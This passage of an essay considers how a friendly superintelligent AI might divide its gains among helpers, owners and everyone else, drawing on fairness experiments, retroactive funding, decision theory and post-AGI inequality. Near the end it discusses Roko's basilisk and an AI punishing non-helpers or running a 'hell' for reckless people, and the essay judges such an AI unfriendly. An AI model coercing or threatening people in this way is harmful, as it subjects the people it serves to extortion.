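
Her supporters can answer that the amount should reflect what she did for others as well as what she sacrificed, and that a large reward would take almost nothing from each of them. If each of eight billion people gave up a millionth of an equal share, the AI would have 8,000 shares to divide. With 10,000 helpers, each would get an extra four fifths of a share, and nobody else would notice the loss. If each person gave up a thousandth of a share, each helper would get 800 extra shares.

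This is a better argument for reward than the earlier example of ten people, where rewarding two helpers took a fifth of everyone else's equal share. But it depends on there being few helpers. If miners, teachers and taxpayers also count as helpers, there could be billions of them, and taking a thousandth of everyone's share would give each helper at most a few thousandths of a share more.

The donor also differs from the rescuers in the 2011 thread because she was in danger herself. She is more like one of ten trapped miners who digs a way out for all of them. The others should thank her, but she had an excellent reason to dig anyway, and she has already received the main benefit, her own survival.

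### Helpers who took a salary

Many helpers have also been paid already. An engineer at an AI company earns a salary and perhaps owns shares in the company. Does she deserve anything more?

Under Miller's theory, she deserves nothing more if her salary matched the value of her work to other people. But it probably didn't. Her employer paid her for her value to the company, and the eight billion people whose lives she helped to save never offered to pay for her work. If their survival counts towards her contribution, no salary could have come close to matching its value.

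People don't usually reason this way about others who save lives for a living. A surgeon may charge a few thousand pounds for an operation worth far more than that to the patient. The patient is grateful for years, but he doesn't think he owes her half his wealth. Once she has been paid, she still deserves thanks but has no further claim to his resources. If the same goes for AI, the people with the best case for extra resources are those who received nothing for helping, such as donors, volunteers, and anyone who gave up a profitable project because it was too dangerous.

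A researcher who turned down $400,000 a year to do safety work for $100,000 has given up $1.5 million after five years, which is in effect a large donation. A colleague who did equally good work at the full market rate has made no such sacrifice. If rewards depended only on contribution, the two would receive the same, but many people would probably feel that the one who took the pay cut deserves more. If so, they care about sacrifice as well as results.

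It is harder to say whether shareholders deserve more. They took a risk in return for a share of the profits, so if they deserve a reward for that risk, the profits may be it. Whether a friendly AI should respect their shares is a question of what they are entitled to rather than what they deserve.

### How people divide earned money

Economists have tested what ordinary people think is fair when one person has earned more than another. In an experiment in *Fair Shares* (Konow 2000), undergraduates in Los Angeles divided earnings between two other people who had done a task. The students were anonymous, had nothing to gain, and knew how much each worker had done. They generally divided the money in proportion to performance.

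Konow called the underlying rule the accountability principle. A person's fair share depends on things she could control, such as how hard she worked, and not on things she couldn't, such as an arbitrary rate of pay. People who were dividing money between themselves and someone else followed the rule less closely. Konow attributed this partly to selfishness and partly to people persuading themselves that what suited them was fair.

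Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007), in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, studied how many people hold each of several views of fairness. They gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each (about $50 at the time). Each student could invest up to 200 kroner in each of two games. A random draw decided whether a student's investments would double or quadruple. The experimenters then paired the students, told them what each had invested and earned, and asked each to propose a division of the pair's total. They chose one of the two proposals at random to take effect.

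Suppose Kari invests 200 kroner and it quadruples to 800, while Ola invests 100 and it doubles to 200. They have 1,000 kroner to divide.

| Fairness ideal | Rule | Kari | Ola | Estimated share of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Half each | 500 | 500 | 43.5% |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to what each chose to invest | 667 | 333 | 38.1% |
| Libertarian | Each keeps what his or her investment produced | 800 | 200 | 18.4% |

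The 96 students in the experiment disagreed, even though they were of similar age and had chosen the same school. Over half thought that someone who invested more should get more, but the sample is too small to show whether the strict or the liberal egalitarians were the larger group.

The researchers had to estimate these shares because most students also wanted money for themselves. In 31% of the proposals the other person got nothing, and 75 of the 96 students offered less than any of the three ideals required. In their model, a student keeps m + (γ/β)X, where m is what she considers her fair share, X is the total, γ is how much she cares about money, and β is how much she cares about fairness. A student whose γ/β was in the middle of the range and who thought an even split of 1,000 kroner was fair would offer about 350. Roughly 35% of students acted mostly in line with their ideal, and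 another 35% gave fairness so little weight that they most often offered nothing.

If students had picked whichever ideal paid them best in each pairing, they could have justified asking for an average of 59% of the total when the ideals differed, compared with 50% when the ideals all agreed. They asked for 73% when the ideals differed and 71% when they agreed, a gap small enough to be chance. So there is little sign that these students chose their principles to get more money, although Konow's results are a reason not to assume the same of donors.

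The difference between the liberal egalitarian and the libertarian matters a great deal for a friendly AI. Suppose two donors each gave $1,000, and one happened to back the project that succeeded. Under Hubinger's retroactive reward, she would get everything and the other donor nothing. This is the libertarian rule, which had the fewest supporters in the experiment. The liberal egalitarians would pay both donors the same. A real donor, though, can improve her chances by choosing carefully, whereas the students couldn't control their rate of return. She might deserve credit for good judgement, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

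### From Norway to sixty countries

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, studied a broader sample than business students. They recruited 1,000 adults in Norway and 1,000 in the United States as "spectators" with no money at stake. Each spectator decided whether to redistribute money between two real online workers, one of whom had initially received $6 for a task and the other nothing. Some spectators learned that a lottery had decided who got the $6, and others that it had gone to the more productive worker. For a third group, a lottery had again decided, but each dollar they gave the unpaid worker took two from the other.

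Across all three groups, 63% of Norwegians divided the money equally, compared with 42% of Americans. Only 15% of Norwegians left the winner with everything, compared with 32% of Americans. Fewer than 1% of spectators gave the loser more than the winner.

Almås and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when both workers get the same and 1 when one gets everything. The average was 0.24 in Norway and 0.43 in the United States. When the winner had been more productive rather than lucky, it was higher by about 0.15 in Norway and 0.20 in the United States. Making redistribution expensive had almost no effect, which is a reason to doubt that the public will accept unequal shares because equal ones are inefficient.

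The researchers counted spectators as egalitarians if they divided equally even when one worker had done better, and as libertarians if they left a lottery winner with everything. They used the difference between the groups to estimate how many were meritocrats, who accept inequality from performance but not from luck. Meritocrats made up 42.5% of Norwegians and 37.5% of Americans. The main difference between the countries was that Norway had more egalitarians and the United States had more libertarians.

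Their group then ran a similar experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025, *Fairness Across the World*). The source of an inequality again mattered much more to people than the cost of removing it. They disagreed most about whether inequality that came from luck was fair. According to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Norwegians accepted the least inequality and the Chinese accepted the most. The libertarian view was most common in China and India, and the meritocratic view in rich Western countries. The intuition that people should get more for doing more, and only for that, may therefore be less universal than it seems in the West.

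The study appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026. In a press release, AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, Ingvild Almås suggested that culture might explain some of the differences and said her team would look at religion next. Bertil Tungodden, another of the researchers, told Science Norway that in some cultures there is no such thing as luck, because everything that happens has a meaning. Someone who believes that would see a lottery winner quite differently from someone who thinks the draw was random.

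People in some places don't reward effort much. *How Fair Shares Compare* (Jakiela, 2014) found that what villagers in western Kenya gave others did not generally depend on how much those others had added to the total through their own work. More educated villagers and those who lived closer to the road did reward effort.

### What an AI following CEV could learn

The choices people made in these experiments are evidence of what they want, which an AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition would be trying to find out. But the experiments can't show what is just. Even if every spectator had left the lottery winner with her six dollars, a luck egalitarian would have had no reason to change her mind.

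Such an AI would find some support for rewarding helpers. In most of these experiments, people accepted larger differences when they came from performance than when they came from luck. But many people prefer equal division even when performance differs, and much of the world disagrees with the West about inequality that comes from luck, so CEV would have little agreement to act on.

The AI would then have to work out how people's views would change if they knew more and had thought longer. When the same group of economists studied Norwegian pupils aged about 10 to 18, most of the youngest were strict egalitarians and almost none were meritocrats, while most of the oldest were meritocrats. Jakiela, Edward Miguel and Vera te Velde analysed a randomised trial of an education programme for young women in Kenya and found some evidence that doing better at school made people more meritocratic.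 One could take these results to mean that people come to favour rewarding contribution as they learn more.

A less flattering explanation is that people who do well come to believe in merit because it justifies their position. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that richer people are more meritocratic than poorer people in the same country. If self-interest explains this difference, their belief is a rationalisation like Fred's reason for killing Steve, and CEV would discount it. The AI can't determine from the experiments which explanation is right.

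People's answers could also change because far more would be at stake in dividing a friendly AI's resources than in these experiments. The workers were dividing six dollars, and the average student in the 2007 experiment went home with 447 kroner. Fehr and Wu (2026) point out that fairness does affect decisions with much higher stakes, such as whether young men volunteer to defend their country. But someone who would let a better worker keep all six dollars might still object if a programmer got half the galaxies for being better at the job.

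Both people in each pair also had a chance to earn something. No experimenter asked spectators to take money from a third person who had never heard of the task and whose life the workers had put at risk. In *They Never Had a Chance*, Dong, Huang and Lien (2022) found that people judge merit differently depending on why one person outperformed another. So many ordinary people seem to share some of Rawls's worry about circumstances, and might be less willing to reward a donor at the girl's expense than at the neighbour's.

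Finally, the spectators knew whether the winner had been productive or lucky. Cappelen, Möllerström and colleagues (2022) studied what meritocrats do when they aren't sure, in *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behavior*. Suppose one of two workers has $6, which she probably earned but may have won in a lottery. A meritocrat who lets her keep it all is probably right, but if she was lucky, he should have split it equally and is wrong by $3. If he gives her $5 and the other worker $1, he is certain to be wrong, but never by more than $2. People differ in how they weigh the chance of a mistake against its size. In the experiment, uncertainty moved a majority of meritocrats strongly towards equal division. It would be much harder to trace who made a friendly AI possible than to find out who did better at an online task, so many people who believe in rewarding contribution might still choose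 something close to equal shares.

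## Reward as an incentive to help

A friendly AI could have a reason to reward its helpers even if they deserve nothing. If people expect a reward, more of them may help, which would make the AI more likely to exist.

Hubinger compares his four ways to divide the benefits by what each would encourage people to do today. If the AI uses all resources wherever they do the most good, he thinks people have neither good nor bad incentives. If shares depend on who already controls resources, people have a reason to seize control of AI systems instead of making them safe. He thinks retroactive reward creates the best incentives, because anyone who wants a large share has to do a lot of good to get it.

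Of the options Hubinger lists, he prefers some mixture of retroactive reward and using resources where they do the most good. He doesn't want the AI to rely on retroactive reward alone, because the people who did the most good before the singularity might do none afterwards, and it could be a moral catastrophe if they owned most of the future.

### Why survival may not be motive enough

People already have one selfish reason to help, which is that they would like to live. A reader of *Would a FAI reward us for helping create it?* saw no advantage to the AI in offering more, and joked that people would just have to help for the sake of not being turned into smiley faces. (The joke refers to an old worry that an AI built to make people smile might fill the universe with tiny pictures of smiles.)

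But one person's help usually makes very little difference to whether she survives. Suppose a donor's $1,000 raises the chance of a friendly AI by one in a billion, and an equal share of its benefits is worth $10 million. Her expected gain is one cent, so if she is selfish she keeps her money, even though the expected gain to the world's eight billion people together is about $80 million.

A small reward could change her mind. Suppose she thinks a friendly AI has a 10% chance of existing and trusts it to pay. Assuming a dollar after the singularity is worth as much to her as a dollar today, she breaks even if the AI would give her an extra $10,000, or 0.1% of an equal share. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance that the AI would pay, she needs $100,000, or 1% of a share.

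People who receive smaller shares because of the reward could also gain from it. In the earlier example of ten people and 100 units, rewarding two helpers cut everyone else's portion from 10 units to 8. If the prospect of that reward raises the chance of a friendly AI from 10% to 15%, a farmer who did nothing to help can expect 1.2 units on average, compared with 1 unit under equal shares. He gains as long as the chance rises above 12.5%.

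This is a big advantage over the argument from desert. Someone who relies on desert has to tell the farmer that the helpers' claims outweigh his. On the incentive argument, the reward is in the farmer's own interest, provided that it makes people help.

### Paying for good work afterwards

People have designed several ways of paying for good work once its results are known. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2014) proposed one in *Certificates of impact*. Hubinger is referring to it when he calls his fourth option the retroactive impact certificate solution. Anyone who does something good can "mint" a certificate for it, which Christiano says can be as simple as a line at the bottom of a blog post naming the certificate's owner.

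The owner can then sell the certificate. Suppose investors hold the certificate for a project that led to a malaria vaccine. They could sell it to a philanthropist who wants to prevent malaria, and she would pay what she would have paid, with hindsight, to develop the vaccine herself. Each buyer has to judge how much the project contributed to the vaccine.

Seven years later, the team behind Optimism, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, proposed something similar. Investors in a start-up usually make their money from an exit, such as the sale of the company. Wang (2021) asks what would happen if projects that benefit everyone could have exits too (*Retroactive public goods funding*). Optimism pledged to fund experiments of this kind with its profits from ordering transactions, though it had no profits yet.

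Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, explained that people find it easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be useful. The idea of retroactive funding appeals to people, since Astral Codex Ten's *Lewis Carroll Invented Retroactive Public Goods Funding In 1894* counts at least five independent inventions of it since 1988, besides Carroll's.

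A friendly AI could be the last buyer of such certificates, and helpers could sell them to investors without waiting for it. An investor who thought there was a 1% chance that the AI would one day pay $1 million for a researcher's certificate might give her up to $10,000 for it now. A commenter on *Certificates of impact* worried that investors would only be guessing what later investors would pay, because no one would ever verify how good the work had been. A superintelligence that could work out what each project had achieved would largely solve this problem.

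Reselling certificates also shows how much an effective incentive can differ from what people deserve. The investor might end up with a galaxy for his $10,000, while the researcher who did the work gets only the $10,000. This works as an incentive, since the money motivated her, but anyone who thinks she deserves the galaxy will find it outrageous.

### Whether the AI would pay

The farmer's 1.2 units were an average over futures with a friendly AI and futures without one. Once the AI exists, he gets 10 units if it divides the benefits equally and 8 if it rewards the helpers. The helpers have already helped by then, so an AI that cares about him has a reason to withhold a reward that he would have welcomed beforehand.

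Economists call a plan like this time-inconsistent, because what is best to announce in advance is no longer best to do when the time comes. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave patents as an example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government wants inventors to expect patents, but once a drug exists, the public does better if anyone may copy it. Governments keep protecting patents partly because they want more drugs. Optimism also has a reason to pay this year's projects if it wants people to start others next year. A friendly AI lacks this reason to reward its creators, because it doesn't need anyone to create it again.

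Derek Parfit described the same difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a case that philosophers now call Parfit's hitchhiker. A man's car breaks down in the desert. The only other driver around might take him home for a large reward, but he can't pay until they arrive. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does anything that would be worse for himself. He knows he won't pay once he is home, because paying would then be worse for him. The driver can tell that he won't pay and leaves him there.

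If he had been the sort of person who pays, he would be poorer but safe at home. Some decision theorists conclude that he should choose the policy that works out best overall, even if it requires an act that leaves him worse off when the time comes to perform it. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a version of this view and hold that the man should pay when he gets home. Causal decision theorists disagree. They accept that he would be lucky to be someone who pays, but they say that paying once he is home does nothing to bring about the rescue.

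On the policy view, the AI is in the hitchhiker's position and the people who might create it are in the driver's. But the driver could tell from the hitchhiker's face whether he would pay, while nobody in 2011 could observe a friendly AI to tell whether it would reward them. Suppose a donor gave because she thought there was a 30% chance that the AI would reward her. If her estimate would have been 30% whatever the AI was really going to do, she would have given the same amount either way, so the AI gains nothing by rewarding her.

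The reader who told TwistingFingers that a reward can't change an earlier prediction added that it can't change what sort of person you are either. A supporter of the policy view can reply that a prediction may depend on what the AI will do without anything travelling back in time. A donor who reasons carefully about what a good AI would do may reach the same answer as the AI does when it later considers the question, just as two people doing the same sum get the same result. By choosing to reward donors, the AI would then determine what a careful donor would have predicted.

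This depends on whether donors can predict a superintelligence nearly as well as the driver could read a face, and probably few can. Someone could therefore accept the policy view and still think the AI would gain almost nothing by rewarding donors.

Even if the policy view succeeds, it oddly gives the AI a reason to reward people who helped because they hoped for a reward. It gives no reason to reward a volunteer who never thought about one and would have helped anyway, even though gratitude would favour the volunteer.

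### What a contract would add

With a contract, the donor wouldn't have to guess whether a superintelligence would choose to reward her. If the Singularity Institute had signed an agreement in 2011 promising her $10,000 after the singularity, she would have known what it had promised and on what conditions. The promise would also have given the AI a reason to pay her even after she had helped. No court could force a superintelligence to honour the agreement, but an AI that cared about people would presumably care about keeping promises made to them.

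A friendly AI might still ask whether its builders had the right to promise a donor a larger share. They could give away part of their own shares, but not anyone else's. Suppose the AI divides 100 units equally among ten people, including the donor and two builders who each promised the donor 2 units. The donor ends up with 14 units, the builders have 8 each, and everyone else still has 10. The builders could promise more than their own shares only with the agreement of the people whose shares would shrink.

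Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* discusses deals like this, made before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, arrives. For example, the United States and China might agree to share some future resources before either knows which will dominate. The paper suggests that society could prepare for such deals with AI tools for arbitration, institutions that commit to honouring the deals, and perhaps legal precedents.

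Contracts would leave out some of the people who do the most good. But they would let people set the size of rewards in advance, which matters because a reward that is too large can be dangerous.

### When a larger reward makes people reckless

One of Hubinger's readers thought he was badly mistaken to think that retroactive reward creates the best incentives. Suppose a researcher has two plans. Plan A gives her a 10% chance of saving the world, while plan B gives someone else a 15% chance of saving it. Under either plan, everyone dies if the world isn't saved.

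Let an ordinary survivor's share be worth 1 to her and the saviour's share be worth R. If she dies, she gets nothing. Plan A is then worth 0.10R to her and plan B is worth 0.15, so she chooses A if she is selfish and R is more than 1.5.

| Value of the saviour's share (R) | Plan A | Plan B | What she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | B |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Either |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | A |
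| 801 | 80.1 | 0.15 | A |

By choosing plan A, she raises the chance that everyone dies by five percentage points, which is an expected 400 million deaths among eight billion people. She can still expect to profit, because the AI will exist to reward her only if her gamble succeeds, and nobody will be left to hold her responsible if it fails.

The bottom row uses the earlier example in which everyone gives up a thousandth of a share and each helper gets 800 extra. If a potential helper values 801 shares 801 times as much as one, she would rather have a 0.02% chance of saving the world herself than a 15% chance that someone else does. So a reward that takes very little from each person could still lead her to make a choice that gets them killed.

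Most people are not like this researcher. If her satisfaction is again the square root of what she receives, the saviour's reward R has to be more than 2.25 shares before she prefers plan A. If her satisfaction is instead proportional to what she receives, but everyone else's survival is worth as much to her as ten shares of her own, R has to be above 6.5.

The people most easily tempted are therefore selfish people who always want more. Someone who only wants a comfortable life soon has enough, but more resources are always useful to someone who wants to fill the universe with his followers. Hubinger's critic expected plan A to attract reckless and power-hungry people, especially those whose goals are very different from most people's. This is a good reason to reward helpers with consumption rather than influence.

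It also means that the AI should not just offer whatever attracts the most help. A reader in the 2011 thread guessed that a superintelligence would follow the policy most likely to bring it into existence, and noted that a different policy might be more likely to get you to contribute. The researcher in this example contributes more under plan A, but the AI is less likely to exist.

### Smaller rewards and fairer judgements

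One remedy is to cap the reward, R. A selfish person choosing between a plan with survival chance p and a safer one with survival chance q will take the riskier plan if R is more than q/p. If the AI caps R at 1.5, she will never accept a plan that cuts the chance of survival by more than a third. With a cap of 1.1, she will never accept a cut of more than about 9%. Any reward above 1 leaves some temptation, because the riskier plan might be only slightly worse.

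Hubinger's critic suggested a fairly low cap on rewards, so that someone who saved the world would get about the same as someone in the top percentile of helpfulness. The critic admitted that particularly selfish people would probably still choose plan A, and that a low cap might fail to motivate large sacrifices.

The donor who gives $1,000 needs only a thousandth of an extra share to make up for it, so a cap of 1.5 shares doesn't limit her reward. But the safety researcher who gives up $1.5 million in salary can earn at most half an extra share, or $5 million. If there is a 10% chance of a friendly AI, the expected value of that reward is $500,000, which is less than the salary she gives up. She would need another reason to take the job, such as concern for people's survival.

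Another remedy is for the AI to reward people for the expected results of their choices, given what they knew at the time, instead of the actual results. Plan A made survival less likely than it could have been, so the researcher would get nothing extra for it even though it worked. If she gave up plan A to make way for plan B, which someone else would build, she would raise everyone's chance of survival by five percentage points. The AI could reward her for this, so a selfish person would choose plan B.

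This remedy is also fairer to unlucky helpers, such as a donor who chose sensibly but backed a project that failed. But it gives up much of what made retroactive funding attractive. Buterin argued that people can wait and see what was useful, without having to agree on a forecast. An AI that rewards expected results has to work out which forecasts were reasonable in 2011, as well as measure what everyone contributed. People also have to believe in advance that the AI will judge them this way. If the researcher thinks it will reward her for how well her work turns out, she will still choose plan A.

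### Punishment and threats

Some reckless projects would do harm without killing everyone. Suppose a project is equally likely to prevent a million deaths or to cause three million. On average it causes a net one million deaths, but if the AI rewards good results and ignores bad ones, the project's backer can only gain.

Impact certificates have the same weakness. A commenter on *Certificates of impact* imagined an activity equally likely to be worth $2 or nothing, so its certificate would sell for $1. If the bad outcome were instead $10 worth of harm, the certificate should still sell for $1, because its owner would never have to pay for the harm.

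Hubinger's critic concluded that ideal incentives would have to include punishments. Otherwise people would aim for a huge effect without worrying much about whether it was good or bad, since the worst they could get would be nothing. If incentives were all that mattered, the critic saw no way to avoid some chance of a "hell" after the singularity for people who had been reckless with AI.

An AI that ran a hell to punish people would not be friendly. It could also punish people for risking extinction only if their gambles had succeeded, because a failed gamble would have killed them along with everyone else.

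Someone else replied to the critic that the AI could discourage recklessness without trying to hurt anyone. Each person would start with one unit of influence over the future and lose some of it for endangering the world. Someone whose actions destroyed the world in two thirds of possible timelines would keep a third of a unit. Shares could shrink towards zero but never go below it. An AI that guaranteed everyone a minimum share could still use this scheme to divide the rest.

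The critic doubted that this would deter a gambler. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that her training method will kill everyone. Whether the method works depends little on chance, so if it is sound, it might work in 99% of timelines. An AI that counted timelines would then take away only 1% of her share, even though she had run an 80% risk on her own evidence. To deter her, the AI would have to judge her by that evidence, and it should not excuse her for being overconfident.

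Taking resources from people who don't help can look a lot like extortion. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko speculated that a future AI might punish people who had known about it and failed to help create it, an idea that became known as Roko's basilisk. One reader warned that TwistingFingers's question was "getting into basilisk territory", but thought this probably made no difference, because nobody had any idea what the most likely superintelligences would be like or what policies they would have.

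Another reader advised committing in advance to refusing extortion. Carrying out a threat takes effort or resources, so there is no point in threatening people who are known never to give in. This is the reverse of the hitchhiker's problem, in which he would have been better off if he could be relied on to pay.

When the supply is fixed, though, it is hard to say whether the AI is offering a reward or making a threat. In the example of ten people, those who didn't help get 8 units instead of 10. If they were owed equal shares to begin with, the AI is penalising them by taking a fifth of what is theirs. But if they were owed nothing, because without the helpers there would have been nothing to divide, the AI is giving them 8 units and the helpers more. The neighbour who bought a boat in 2011 can't tell whether he refused extortion or turned down an offer until he knows what he was owed.

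## Leaving the gains with owners, or spending them where they do most good

One view is that the gains from a friendly AI belong to whoever owns the AI, its data centres and the other capital it uses, just as a carmaker's profits belong to its shareholders. On this view, neither the donor nor the neighbour who bought a boat was owed anything. Another view is that nobody has a prior claim to the gains, and the AI should put resources wherever they do the most good. Neither view gives past help any weight of its own or starts from equal shares.

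### What owners are entitled to

Nozick, who defended desert against Rawls, gave ownership its best-known defence in the same book. His entitlement theory has three parts. A person may acquire something nobody owns, provided this doesn't leave others worse off. She may then give or sell it to anyone willing to take it. If someone got a thing by theft or fraud, the wrong must be put right. On this view, a distribution is just if everyone holds their property under these rules, however unequal it is and whatever anyone deserves.

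Nozick asks readers to start from the distribution they think fairest, which might be equal shares. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends up $250,000 richer. Every fan paid willingly, so it is hard to say which step was unjust. To keep shares equal, someone would have to stop the fans from paying or keep taking the money back.

A shareholder in an AI company could make a similar argument. She bought her shares from a willing seller, the engineers agreed to their salaries, and the customers chose to pay. The donor of 2011 gave her money away, so she has no title to anything it produced. Nozick also discusses a medical researcher who makes a new drug from ingredients anyone can get and sells it only on his own terms. He hasn't made the sick worse off, because without him there would be no drug. By this reasoning, the Chamberlens were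 within their rights to keep their forceps secret.

Even on Nozick's terms, though, an AI company's claim to the gains may be weak. Owning a thing doesn't entitle anyone to endanger others with it, so the girl in Azerbaijan can still object to the risk. Authors have sued AI companies for training on their books without permission, and if they are right, the companies owe them something. Most of what a superintelligence could eventually use is also in space, where nobody owns anything yet. Nozick doubted that you come to own a thing by mixing your property with it. He asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or just wastes the juice. Someone who sends a probe to an empty galaxy may likewise not come to own the galaxy.

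Ownership can also go to people who did nothing to make the AI friendly. Suppose an investor bought a thousandth of an AI company because she expected it to make money, and she never asked about safety. An unpaid critic spends three years finding a flaw in the company's training method and publishes the result. Without the critic's work, the AI would have killed everyone. The investor gets a thousandth of the gains and the critic gets nothing. If the investor sells her shares the week before the singularity, the buyer gets that thousandth instead.

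Nozick would accept this, since he denied that a just distribution has to follow merit or any other pattern. But it means owners can't defend their gains with the arguments for rewarding helpers. Some owners did help, by paying for research that made the AI safe, but owning shares is poor evidence of having helped.

### Keeping the present order

Someone who doubts that today's distribution of property is just might still want a friendly AI to respect it, to avoid upheaval. Bostrom and colleagues propose a standard of continuity for this reason. It is meant to limit both "concentration", where wealth or influence becomes more unequal, and "permutation", where people's future positions have less to do with their present ones.

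Suppose three people hold 60, 30 and 10 units of wealth. If they end up with 90, 8 and 2, wealth has become more concentrated. If they end up with 10, 30 and 60, the richest and poorest have swapped places, a permutation that leaves inequality unchanged. Bostrom and colleagues compare one sort of permutation to drawing names from an urn, with each person taking the wealth of whoever they draw. The poor would gain on average, but people who favour redistribution usually want smaller gaps, and swapping a few of the poor with the rich doesn't narrow them.

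They don't predict either change, but they think extreme versions are more likely during a transition to superintelligence than at other times. Income from capital is less evenly spread than wages, and AI could shift income from wages to capital. The first company or country to build a superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over all others. Rapid change could ruin some investors and enrich others who made a lucky bet. And a regime with automated police would no longer need the public's support.

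A reasonable degree of continuity would help keep order and let people make deals before they know who will win. But it doesn't support leaving everything with the winning company. If one start-up's shareholders ended up owning the world, that would mean about as much concentration as possible and a great deal of permutation. An AI that cared about continuity could still redistribute a lot. For example, the three people in the example above could move to 40, 33 and 27 units without anyone changing rank.

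### A company anyone could invest in

If the gains go to owners, one way to make that more acceptable is to have more owners. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and let people and governments all over the world buy shares. He considers the present system a rough approximation of this model, which he suggests without great confidence.

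Shareholders would need to know that the host government wouldn't seize the company once it became enormously valuable. Bostrom suggests that if the United States were the host, it could promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company or tax away its profits. The company could also spread its data centres over several countries. Foreign investors who might otherwise try to sabotage the project would have a stake in its success, and powerful Americans who owned shares would have a reason to defend everyone's property rights.

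The company could also divide votes differently from profits. In Bostrom's example, all shares earn the same profit, but a class A share carries one vote and a class C share carries 1,000. If the company issued a million class A shares and 1,000 class C shares, the class C holders would have half the votes but only 0.1% of the profits. He suggests that class C shares could go to founders and other key parties. That would give the builders influence and leave most of the profits to others, although the danger that some builders are power-hungry is a reason to give them more of the profits and fewer of the votes instead.

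Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer than a project owned by the United States, which has about 4.2% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 1 − *p* when a fraction *p* of people share everything equally and the rest get nothing. A project that benefited all Americans equally and nobody else would therefore score about 0.96. Global share ownership is somewhat less unequal, at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

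By the same formula, an AI that gave everything to 10,000 helpers would score above 0.99999. Anyone who favours rewarding helpers therefore has a reason to combine rewards with a floor, or to distribute only a small part of the supply as rewards.

The comparison makes open investment look better than it should, because it assumes that people would own AI companies in about the same proportions as they own shares in general, while founders and a few large funds own much of the most valuable AI companies. Bostrom admits that each person in a poor country would have very little influence, but replies that they would probably have even less under the realistic alternatives. He also intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence. It could determine who holds shares when a friendly AI arrives, but it doesn't settle whether the AI should honour them.

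### Owners who race

Hubinger objected to ownership because people who expect it have a reason to grab control of AI systems instead of making them safe. Suppose two companies are equally likely to build the first superintelligence, and there is an 80% chance that it will be friendly. If one company skipped some safety tests, its chance of winning would rise to 70%, but its rival would have to hurry too, and the chance of a friendly AI would fall to 65% whoever won.

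| What the investor owns | Expected share of the gains with the tests | Expected share without them |
|---|---|---|
| All of the company that could skip the tests | 40% | 45.5% |
| Half of each company | 40% | 32.5% |

A selfish investor who owns only the first company would skip the tests. If she owns half of each company, she doesn't care which wins, so she would keep the tests. Open investment could therefore weaken Hubinger's objection if investors buy into rival companies. But the people running the companies would have to do this themselves, and founders usually have most of their money in their own firm.

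Hubinger also thinks it would be a moral catastrophe if a few owners got everything and did nothing good with it. He wouldn't call an AI aligned if it brought this about.

### Inequality that never ends

Even owners who behaved well during the race might keep their advantage permanently. Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, argued this on 28 December 2024 in his essay *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, also published as *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*.

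At present, it is hard to buy talent with money. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and was much better funded for most of its history, but SpaceX got far ahead of it. Once AI can do all the work, anyone with enough money can run as many copies of the best AI engineer as they like. People without money lose their main source of bargaining power, their labour. A state that no longer needs educated workers or fears their strikes also has less reason to look after them.

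L Rudolf L thinks people could still avoid poverty. If American billionaires' fortunes doubled 16 times, giving 1% of their wealth to foreigners would provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. But hardly anyone could rise by their own efforts, and at best the world would resemble a richer, more unequal and more static Norway. He later added a note saying that he worried less about inequality between people than about humanity as a whole losing power. He developed this main worry with Luke Drago in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025).

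Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied with eight doubts in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. One was that superintelligences might be so well aligned that they would end inequality themselves, either at once or after letting the rich enjoy their status for a generation or two so they didn't feel robbed. Alexander wasn't optimistic about this, because AI companies will want their AI to obey them, and governments will want it to obey the government. He thought it fairly likely that voters would tax the rich, since they would no longer need the rich for economic growth and might resent "immortal unemployed plutocrats".

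He also expected new inequalities to appear. Suppose everyone gets a basic income of $50,000 a year, and investments grow a thousandfold in the first year of the singularity. Someone who invests half her income has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent all of his has only his next $50,000 payment. As Nozick would have predicted, the same thing would happen if an AI gave everyone equal shares at the start, unless it kept intervening.

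L Rudolf L argued, in Alexander's summary, that everyone would earn the same return, so the distribution of wealth would stay roughly fixed. A year later, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel were more pessimistic. They expect the distribution to become steadily more unequal.

Trammell and Patel think inequality has stayed in check because workers and machines depend on each other. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulate hammers, the return on each hammer falls and wages rise. Robots that can do everything don't need workers, so their owners can keep accumulating them without the return on each one falling nearly as fast. Capital's share of income, which has been between 20% and 40% in rich countries, would rise towards 100%.

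In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and cheap houses are of little use to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel therefore think the Gini coefficient for income might reach about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

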